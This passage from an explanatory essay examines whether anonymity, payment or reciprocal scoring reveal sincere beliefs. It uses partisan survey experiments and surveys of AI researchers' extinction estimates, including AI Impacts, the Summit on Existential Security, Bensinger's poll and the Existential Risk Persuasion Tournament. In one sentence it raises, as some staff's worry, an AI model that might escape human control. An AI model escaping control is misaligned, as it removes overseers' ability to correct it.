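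Bullock and colleagues use a simple model to show whom payment should affect. Suppose a Democrat chooses between two answers, and thinks the one that flatters Democrats has probability *p* of being right and the other has probability 1 − *p*. Out of honesty, the Democrat values each answer at its probability of being right. A payment of *I* for a correct answer multiplies that value by 1 + *I*, and loyalty adds *c* to the value of the Democratic answer. The Democrat will give the Democratic answer whenever *c* is at least (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*). If *p* is 20%, *c* must be at least 0.6 without payment, and at least 1.2 when *I* is 1. But if *p* is 50%, the threshold is zero whatever the payment. People who have no idea which answer is right lose nothing by being loyal, so paying for correct answers won't change what they say.

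A second experiment, in 2012, therefore offered some people money for admitting they didn't know an answer. Bullock and colleagues analysed responses from 795 Democrats and Republicans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The gap between the parties' answers was 0.145 among people who received a flat fee. It was 0.058, or 60% smaller, among those who could earn between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. Another group could also choose "don't know" for a smaller but certain payment, and its gap was about 80% smaller than the flat-fee group's.

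People in that group chose "don't know" for 48% of their answers. Some of them were offered only a fifth as much for "don't know" as for a correct answer, and they still chose it 46% of the time. A blind guess had about a one-in-five chance of being right, so they either thought no answer was much more likely than the others or preferred a sure payment. The 80% figure doesn't show that the parties agree about the facts. Bullock and colleagues gave every "don't know" the same score, whichever party the person supported, so each one automatically shrank the gap. That scoring makes sense if a "don't know" means passing up a chance to cheer for one's party.

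Prior and colleagues ran two experiments on national samples, with five economic questions in each. 618 people completed the 2004 survey, and a random group of them earned $1 for each correct answer. Of the 1,511 people who completed the 2008 survey, a third earned $2 per correct answer, and another third saw a message asking them to be as accurate as they could. Both the money and the message significantly reduced partisan differences in their answers.

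The message stated that the questions had right and wrong answers. It offered no money, so it can't have worked by paying people enough to set loyalty aside. It may have worked because, as Prior and colleagues argue, many partisans otherwise treat a factual question as a request for their opinion. Some of the disagreement in ordinary surveys could then come from how people understand the question rather than from deliberate lying.

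Later experiments differ on how much of the gap payment removes, and researchers disagree about what the reduction means. On the cheerleading view, payment reveals beliefs people already held. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues instead that payment changes those beliefs, because it makes people consider what they know more carefully and keep their biases in check. Nobody pays voters to do this at the polls, so the unpaid answer may be a better guide to how they will act.

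Many respondents may have had no firm belief to reveal. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and reasons that it must be high because a Republican is president. A summary of Bullock's later work, Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts*, calls this "congenial inference". Bullock thinks it is hard to distinguish from cheerleading, and that a large number of people don't know the answers. Similarly, someone who has never worked out a probability of extinction from AI could easily choose one that suits their side of the debate, and payment or anonymity would then have no sincere estimate to uncover.

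### Hiding each answer in the total

An organiser can also design a question so that even a named answer reveals little about the person giving it. In a *randomised response* survey, each person privately tosses a coin before answering a sensitive question. Those who get heads say "yes" regardless of the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is honest or came from the coin, but the organiser can still estimate the share of people whose honest answer is "yes".

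Suppose 65% say "yes". The coin accounts for 50 percentage points, and the other 15 must come from the half of the sample who got tails. The true share is therefore 15 out of 50, or 30%. In general, the true share is twice the share of "yes" answers, minus one.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people and a true share of 30%, a direct question has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points if everyone answers honestly. With the coin, the margin is about 6 points, because the calculation doubles the "yes" share and so doubles its random error. The organiser would need about 4,300 people to be as precise as with 1,000 honest direct answers.

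The coin also protects only people who say "yes". Anyone who says "no" must have got tails and mean it. That matters little for a question about drug use, because few people mind admitting that they abstain, but on AI risk either answer could embarrass someone. A die can protect both answers. People who roll a 1 say "yes", those who roll a 6 say "no", and everyone else answers honestly. For the same precision, this would need about 2.5 times as many people as a direct question answered honestly.

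A *list experiment* hides individual answers without coins or dice. The organiser gives a random half of the sample four harmless statements and asks only how many are true. The other half gets the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of people must have counted the sensitive statement. A respondent who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three, but one who answers "five" admits to the sensitive statement.

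List experiments are usually much less precise than the coin-flip method. Suppose each harmless statement is true of half the sample, independently of the others. With 1,000 people split into two groups, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so if the estimate is 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 43%. Most of the error arises because people differ in how many of the harmless statements apply to them. Organisers can reduce it by choosing statements that tend to be true of different people, so that nearly everyone has a similar count.

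Neither method directly measures a probability such as p(doom), because both need a statement that is true or false. An organiser could use "I think the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is above 10%", and repeat the exercise with 1% and 50% to see how estimates are spread. The small number of specialists would be a serious problem, because even with 200 people the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points with the coin and 29 with the list. A survey of one company's safety researchers could hardly show whether a minority or a majority agreed with the statement.

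Bullock and colleagues doubt that list experiments would help with partisan answers. A list protects people who are afraid to tell the truth, but someone who enjoys giving a false answer can still falsely include the statement in their count or leave it out.

### When a change of design can change the answer

Indirect questions therefore need a large sample of people who are hiding something and trust the procedure enough to follow it. A person who gets heads but is unwilling to say "yes" to a false statement will distort the estimate.

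Anonymity is unlikely to change people's answers unless they prepare new ones for the survey. The ECB's *Forecast processes and methodologies* (2024) mentions that some panelists make longer-term forecasts only for its survey, so they have no public number to copy. An AI researcher who has never stated a p(doom) is in a similar position. One who has given the same figure in several interviews can repeat it, and may want to, since a different answer would mean admitting, at least to themselves, that the public one was wrong.

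Payment reduced the partisan gap when organisers could look up the right answer and many respondents would give up a loyal answer for pennies. Respondents also had to know the truth, be able to work it out, or have the option of being paid to say "don't know". Organisers can't look up the answer to a question about extinction, and what people gain by posturing on it can easily be worth more to them than pennies. The message that Prior and colleagues showed respondents would be easier to use because it costs nothing, but it also promised them a count of their correct answers at the end, which organisers couldn't provide for a question about extinction.

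## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

Most AI researchers have never published a probability of human extinction, so unlike many economists, they have no public forecast to repeat in an anonymous survey. Medians in the main surveys range from 5% to 30%, but most of that spread seems to come from whom the organisers asked and how they worded the question.

Few of these surveys are strictly *anonymous*, meaning that nobody can link an answer to a name. In a *confidential* survey, the organiser can make the link but promises not to publish it. That promise may reassure respondents who are hiding an opinion from the public, but it does less for those hiding one from colleagues, because the field is so small that the organiser may well be a colleague.

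### Researchers across the field

The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses. The invitation was vague about the subject, offered $50 and promised to anonymise the results. Each person received a private link. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace mentions that she usually recognises a very small fraction of the names, so the survey seems to have been confidential rather than anonymous.

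Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random. One group of 1,321 gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another 655 answered the same question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5%. The remaining 661 gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean was 19.4%.

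These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Part of the jump in the median comes from people answering in round numbers. Of those asked about loss of control, 51.4% answered 10% or more, just enough to bring the median to 10%. But the mean also rose, by more than chance would usually produce. Describing how the disaster would happen probably made it easier to imagine. Many respondents must have worked out a number on the spot, so they would have had no settled belief to hide.

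Grace's own check on the data supports the same conclusion. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence for Grace's point that worried researchers did not create the headline figure by replying in greater numbers. It also suggests that 5% is what a technically trained person tends to say about a disaster they have barely considered and can't rule out.

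Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but had not yet published the results when she wrote *FAQ*.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) objected to asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that this treats them as oracles and hides how uncertain they are. Their survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and offered no payment. About 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people (4.3%) and published a selection without names.

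Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, ahead of misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. It is fair evidence against the idea that researchers think about little else, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and regards a flood of fake news as nearly certain could easily name fake news. The 3.4% may also understate concern about extinction, because the team separately counted the 4.0% of answers about aligning and controlling AI, and a researcher who fears losing control of AI may have extinction in mind without writing the word.

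### Safety specialists

People who work on AI risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The results were published without names and cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which is the median among AI researchers in general.

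Anyone who answered but withheld consent is missing from these figures. People with embarrassing estimates have the most reason to withhold it, and among these respondents 1% might be as embarrassing as 99%. So the missing answers could have moved the median in either direction.

The 25% is also not an estimate of extinction. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was the larger danger, but added that such a future would not necessarily be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

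One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety. The organisers agreed that they had selected people concerned about existential risk, but thought many had answered before reading the memos. The complaint about invitations applies directly to the 25% figure, while the complaint about the memos applies more to a different part of the survey, which asked where money should go.

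*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts wording for the audience of an event at Harvard and found an even higher median, in the 40% to 60% band, before the event. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, answered two years after the AI Impacts sample, and picked from bands instead of giving their own numbers. The medians across these groups could range from 5% to about 50% even if everyone reported their beliefs sincerely.

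*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* shows the same divide within a single survey of 111 experts, about a tenth of those invited. They rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers each averaged above 3.2. With differences this large between groups, an effect of anonymity would have to be very large to be noticeable, unless the organiser surveyed the same kind of people both anonymously and by name.

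### The 2021 comparison with signed estimates

An argument in 2021 came closest to testing whether researchers understated the risk in public. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, suspected that researchers kept high estimates private to avoid seeming like cranks. If he was right, an anonymous survey should produce higher estimates than people had given under their own names.

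That May, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four (38%) replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger removed the names before publishing the individual answers, so this survey was also confidential.

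A reader who kept a database of published estimates found that Bensinger's survey ranked about fourth highest of roughly 15, although most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. A high ranking is what one would expect if people understate their estimates in public. But the same reader pointed out that three other surveys had also withheld respondents' names, and all three had produced notably lower figures. These included a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks and the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016.

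The third survey was the most similar. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. So the estimates of two groups of specialists, both promised anonymity, differed by a factor of two or three within a year.

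MIRI's staff account for some of the gap. They were five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, but only one of the 43 who told Clarke's team. Their average answer to Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what people intended was 80%. Most of the gap remains without them, because the median answer among respondents who named another employer was still 26%. Clarke's team also wrote to more organisations, including several that don't work mainly on advanced AI.

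Bensinger may have influenced the answers. Some respondents had followed the forum argument that prompted the survey, and many would have known that he thought the risk was high. Anyone who wanted his good opinion had a reason to give a higher estimate, and confidentiality did not hide their answers from him. It is hard to say how much this mattered. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with various logos, including MIRI's, and Grace noticed no systematic effect on response rates. That is only weak reassurance about Bensinger's survey, because a logo could change people's answers without changing how many reply.

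Clarke's team offered a list of answers, while Bensinger let people write any number. The list started at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this made low answers seem normal to respondents. Scales can have such effects. Grace describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates first read the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. But the middle option on the list from Clarke's team was 20%, twice the median answer, so respondents weren't simply choosing the middle of the scale.

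The definitions probably mattered more. Clarke's team counted any existential catastrophe that better development, use or governance of AI could have avoided. This includes deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's questions mostly left out, so the Clarke figure should have been higher. But Bensinger asked about losing a drastic share of the future's value, which sounds much more likely than an existential catastrophe, even if the organisers meant nearly the same thing by both. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value, though other readers thought the phrase meant losing most of it.

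Respondents' comments show how much their estimates depended on how they interpreted the question. One answered 50% to the question about AI systems but said the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56% but would have answered 38% on a literal reading. A difference of more than two-thirds between two surveys is therefore poor evidence that anyone was hiding their beliefs, since one person's estimate can change that much with the interpretation.

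The blank employer fields in Bensinger's data fit his suspicion better than the headline figures do. Seventeen of the 44 respondents left their employer blank, and on the question about AI systems they averaged about 45%, compared with 28% for people who named an employer other than MIRI. People with high estimates may have been more careful to avoid being identified. Some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI, but if two of them did and gave MIRI's average answer, the other 15 would still average about 40%. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, and some people skip optional questions for no particular reason.

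Another commenter in the discussion reported feeling this pressure. In two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by a high number, the commenter gave unusually low probabilities of transformative AI arriving within ten years, and noticed this afterward. The commenter also felt uneasy answering 65% in the 2020 survey for things that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%, but gave the honest answer anyway. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the wish to seem reasonable can persist even in an anonymous survey.

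Even if everyone who publishes an estimate is sincere, published estimates could also be low if optimists are more willing to publish than pessimists. Bensinger thought this was a large part of the explanation. If the first few people to publish happened to be optimists, other optimists might feel encouraged to publish and pessimists might keep quiet. An anonymous survey would then produce higher numbers because it also reached the people who had kept quiet.

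His survey also gave him reason to doubt his impressions of the field. In 2017, after years of talking to people in it, he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim similar to his survey question about safety research. Of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description, 11 (58%) did so. He attributed the difference partly to changes in the field since 2017. His private conversations may also have given him too gloomy a picture, since people have reasons to agree with a pessimist when talking to one.

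By 2026 some researchers were giving very high estimates under their own names. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%. He also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. Both figures are well above the Summit's median of 25%. They show that some people working on AI no longer need anonymity to give such high estimates. They don't show that signed estimates are now higher than unsigned ones, because journalists seek out striking numbers and the Summit's unsigned answers went up to 95%.

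### Whether company staff answer differently

If working for an AI company changes what people believe, or what they will tell a researcher, company staff should answer differently from other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduces the panel (LEAP for short), describes its members as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public answer as well. The institute plans to track who proves accurate, so it has to know who gave each answer.

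The institute compared every pair of expert groups on the forecasts where one direction clearly meant faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold the institute used. The other 12 or so may be real differences, but the same people answered many questions, so one unusual group of respondents could produce several significant results. The institute concluded that the groups do not discernibly differ, and that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than other people.

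These forecasts cover topics such as investment, scientific discovery and the use of AI at work. In some, panelists predicted one another's answers. None was about extinction, though the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's later forecasts about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. An employee whose view of how fast AI will advance is ordinary could still have an unusual view of whether it will kill people.

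The comparison could also have missed a real difference. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the other 56 would dilute any effect specific to those companies. Even with 76 people on each side, a test at the 5% level would miss a gap of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. The other groups also have their own incentives. If company staff talk up AI to sell it and policy researchers talk it up to get attention for their work, the two groups' forecasts will match even though both are too high.

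The LEAP result also doesn't rule out that AI company employees exaggerate in public. If they privately agreed with everyone else, the groups would look alike in a confidential survey, as they did, because employees would have little reason to exaggerate there. The result is some evidence that working for these companies has not changed what people sincerely believe about AI progress, but hardly any evidence about what employees say when their employer is listening.

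Testing that would require comparing the panelists' confidential forecasts with their own public statements. The institute made a looser comparison, between the panel and the heads of AI companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by then. A company head may be posturing, but could also sincerely expect more from AI than the average expert does, and may turn out to be right.

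In the London survey, which did cover extinction, the share of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry was also about the same in industry as in universities, Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. These results are compatible, because where researchers work may affect their view of public fears without affecting what they fear most themselves. But only about 3% of either group named existential risk, so the survey was unlikely to detect a difference unless it was large.

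### Unnamed testimony from inside the companies

Reporters also offer anonymity, and their reports can be more dramatic than any survey. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe.

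This is valuable evidence that such views exist inside both companies, and the companies' replies did not treat the concern as absurd. But it doesn't show how common those views are. A survey organiser knows how many people received the question, whereas a reporter hears from people who are willing to talk and the contacts they suggest. A reporter could describe 30 people as "many" whether they were 30% of a department of 100 or 1% of a company of 3,000.

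The sources were also not answering the same question. One person may think a model unsafe to release because criminals would use it for hacking, and another because it might escape human control, but neither has given a probability of extinction. The report therefore doesn't show that most staff have a high p(doom), and it isn't directly comparable to the Summit's 25%.

People who talk to reporters also usually want something to happen as a result. An employee who thinks the company is being reckless may hope that publicity will force it to slow down, and is more likely to call a reporter than a contented colleague is. The employee is risking a job to speak, which if anything suggests sincerity, but reporters still hear from worried employees more often than from unworried ones.

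The use of anonymity doesn't prove that staff are afraid to admit their general view of the risk, since Hubinger, Irving and Williams all gave theirs by name. An employee can't easily discuss by name how an unreleased model behaved in internal tests, because that is company information. The unnamed sources may therefore have wanted anonymity because of what they disclosed rather than because of their views on the risk.

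### Who replies, and what they want the result to be

Survey organisers can't make people answer, even by promising anonymity. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, describes several reactions to AI Impacts' 2023 survey invitation. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took a doomer's point of view. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people who are keen to be heard.

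In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility of a large response bias. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If only 20 in every 100 researchers really held that view, and 30% of them replied compared with 10% of the rest, the sample would contain six worried researchers and eight others. The worried would then make up 43% of respondents, and the overall response rate would be 14%, almost exactly what AI Impacts achieved.

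Grace has good reasons to think the real effect is much smaller. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most recipients couldn't have known that extinction would come up. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Her strongest evidence is the 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject, since they are unlikely to have replied out of concern. But this doesn't show whether people like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and dislike how the survey treats it, are less likely to respond. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only 12 answered, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

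Those two were trying to influence the published result by refusing to take part. Respondents can also influence it by giving a false number, and anonymity makes this safer because nobody will ask them to defend it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the 2023 survey and later regretted it, telling Scientific American that vague talk of extinction serves as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. A researcher who felt that way beforehand could have entered zero regardless of what they believed. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but wants governments to act could report 50% and think this serves the public.

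Loyalty can bias anonymous answers even when respondents aren't being calculating. American partisans gave answers that favoured their party in surveys where nobody they knew would see their scores. Likewise, a person whose friends and career are in AI safety may feel that giving a low probability of extinction is disloyal, and a person who is tired of hearing about doom may enjoy answering zero.

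The effect of such answers depends on whether the organiser reports the mean or the median. If ten of the 59 Summit respondents believed 50% but wrote 95%, they would raise the mean by nearly eight points, but the median would not change because both figures are above it. The median is less robust when answers cluster at a few round numbers. In the AI Impacts question about losing control of AI, about 340 of 661 people answered 10% or more. If ten of them had written 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

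## Paying forecasters for predicting one another

Several schemes for paying forecasters on questions like extinction score each person's answer against other people's answers, because there is no outcome to score it against. They can reward honesty only if the others are honest too.

### How reciprocal scoring works

The best-known of these schemes is *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that cannot talk to each other. Everyone submits a forecast, and the organiser pays each forecaster a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between their forecast and the other group's median. Suppose the payment is $100 minus $1 for each squared percentage point of difference, and the other group's median for some risk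 is 4%. A forecaster who said 5% earns $99, and one who said 10% earns $64.

Forecasters in each group know only that those in the other are skilled and can read the same evidence. Their best guess at what the other group will conclude should therefore be what they conclude from the evidence themselves. Both groups should then arrive at the truth, or their best estimate of it, without coordinating.

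In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster gives weight *α* to being close to the truth and weight *π* to winning the prize for being close to the others' average. The best report is then (*αt* + *πm*)/(*α* + *π*), where *t* is the forecaster's own estimate of the truth and *m* is the average they expect from the others. A forecaster who thinks the others are unbiased expects their average to equal *t*, so the best report is *t*. A larger prize doesn't change that, but it gives people more reason to do research, since better information brings them closer to the truth and so to one another.

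Forecasters rewarded for matching one another can also settle on an answer that takes little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. The proposed solution is to include one person, Anna, whom the others know will work hard regardless. Bob and Charlie can then match her only by working hard themselves.

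That solution depends on the rule that everyone must match. If the organiser instead pays people for being close to the median, one conscientious person in a large group hardly moves the median, so everyone else could settle on a lazy answer and lose almost nothing.

Forecasters might also adjust their answers because they expect the other team to be biased, or leave out something that only they know. Friends on opposite teams might agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people with good track records, hiding who is on which team, and making the teams large. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it.

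### The randomised trial

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited people online and asked them ten questions about 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. After exclusions, they had 1,284 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. The 433 people in the control group could win one of five $100 prizes by lottery. Another 423 competed for the same prizes by trying to come closest to the actual outcomes. The remaining 428 tried to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters.

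Karger and colleagues measured errors on a scale where the control group's average is zero and lower is better. The median error was −0.34 in the control group, −0.53 with ordinary scoring and −0.52 with reciprocal scoring. The two scoring methods were statistically indistinguishable, and both were clearly better than the control. On a second measure, which also covered people's estimates of how high or low each outcome could go, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but still did better than the lottery.

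This is good evidence that a prize for matching skilled forecasters works about as well as a prize for accuracy, at least on questions like these. It is weaker evidence about peers predicting each other. Lehmann points out that the participants were trying to match superforecasters, whom they had good reason to trust more than themselves. The organisers had also offered the superforecasters a prize for matching the actual outcomes, which tied their forecasts to real events. The organisers couldn't offer such a prize for a question about extinction.

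The trial also didn't test for posturing, because hardly anyone's reputation depends on their forecast of the temperature in Sydney. The improvement probably came from greater effort rather than greater honesty.

A second study was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies, and earned a bonus for matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But they also shared mistakes. Their combined median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of that September.

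Afterwards, 19 of these forecasters completed an anonymous survey about how they had answered. Twelve said they had always reported their true beliefs, and seven said they sometimes had not. The most common reason, given by seven people, was that they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had thought the other group might be biased. Those who had not always reported their beliefs estimated that they had departed from them by only about 15% on average, but the payment had given them a reason to do so.

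### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, applied reciprocal scoring to extinction forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a commitment of at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other risks.

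Karger describes the tournament's four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words. The organisers paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

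Participants seem to have known little about who their teammates were. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant remembers the team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Anonymity would have removed much of the reason to protect a public reputation, although people can still want to look sensible under a username they use for months. The organisers selected and paid the participants, so they could presumably link forecasts to names.

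For dates after 2030, participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the reciprocal score depended on the predictions about other people. In the 2021 design, a single number had served as both the participant's own forecast and their prediction of the group's. Participants in the tournament could score well without moving their own probability towards the group's, but they also lost nothing on this score by stating a probability they didn't believe.

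The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The groups disagreed less about other dangers, so the experts' higher estimates for AI did not simply reflect a habit of giving high numbers. Both groups, for example, gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids.

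The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Either kind of selection could raise the experts' median estimate even if everyone answered honestly.

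Although the superforecasters' estimates were low, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different risks. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Doubts about whether such AI will arrive seem to explain part of the superforecasters' low figure but not much of the gap between the groups.

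Few people changed their minds, despite the bonuses for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassing feedback is remote. Deliberate exaggeration would produce the same pattern, since it is safest where nobody will check, and so would a sincere belief that AI's danger is decades away. Because everyone competed for the same prizes, the results can't show how participants would have answered without them.

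### Accuracy or knowledge of the majority?

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The difference was large for AI, as these median estimates for 2100 show:

| | Superforecasters | Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters | AI experts | Best-scoring fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
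| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

There is reason to trust the lower numbers if people who predict forecasts well also predict events well. Hadshar cites evidence that the two skills go together on short-range questions, but warns that nobody knows whether this holds over decades. There were also only five people in the group of best-scoring AI experts.

Much of the pattern seems to come from knowing the majority. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, whereas a general talent for forecasting should have helped superforecasters predict both groups. Hadshar's simpler explanation is that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

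That doesn't explain why the best-scoring experts also gave low estimates, but people's tendency to assume that others think as they do could. An expert who believes the risk is 0.3% and assumes everyone agrees will guess the superforecasters' median almost exactly. An expert who believes it is 20% and makes the same assumption will be far off, although neither has shown any skill. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

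The scoring may also have favoured low guesses. If the organisers squared errors measured in percentage points, a guess that was far too low would have drawn almost no penalty. When the median was 0.38%, someone who guessed 0.01% would be only 0.37 points out, while someone who guessed 5% would be 4.62 points out and receive a penalty more than 150 times as large.

The link between high scores and low estimates is therefore weak evidence that the low estimates are accurate. It is still some evidence, because people who misjudge their colleagues after months of discussion may misjudge other things too. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

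### Mistaking a prediction about a panel for a belief

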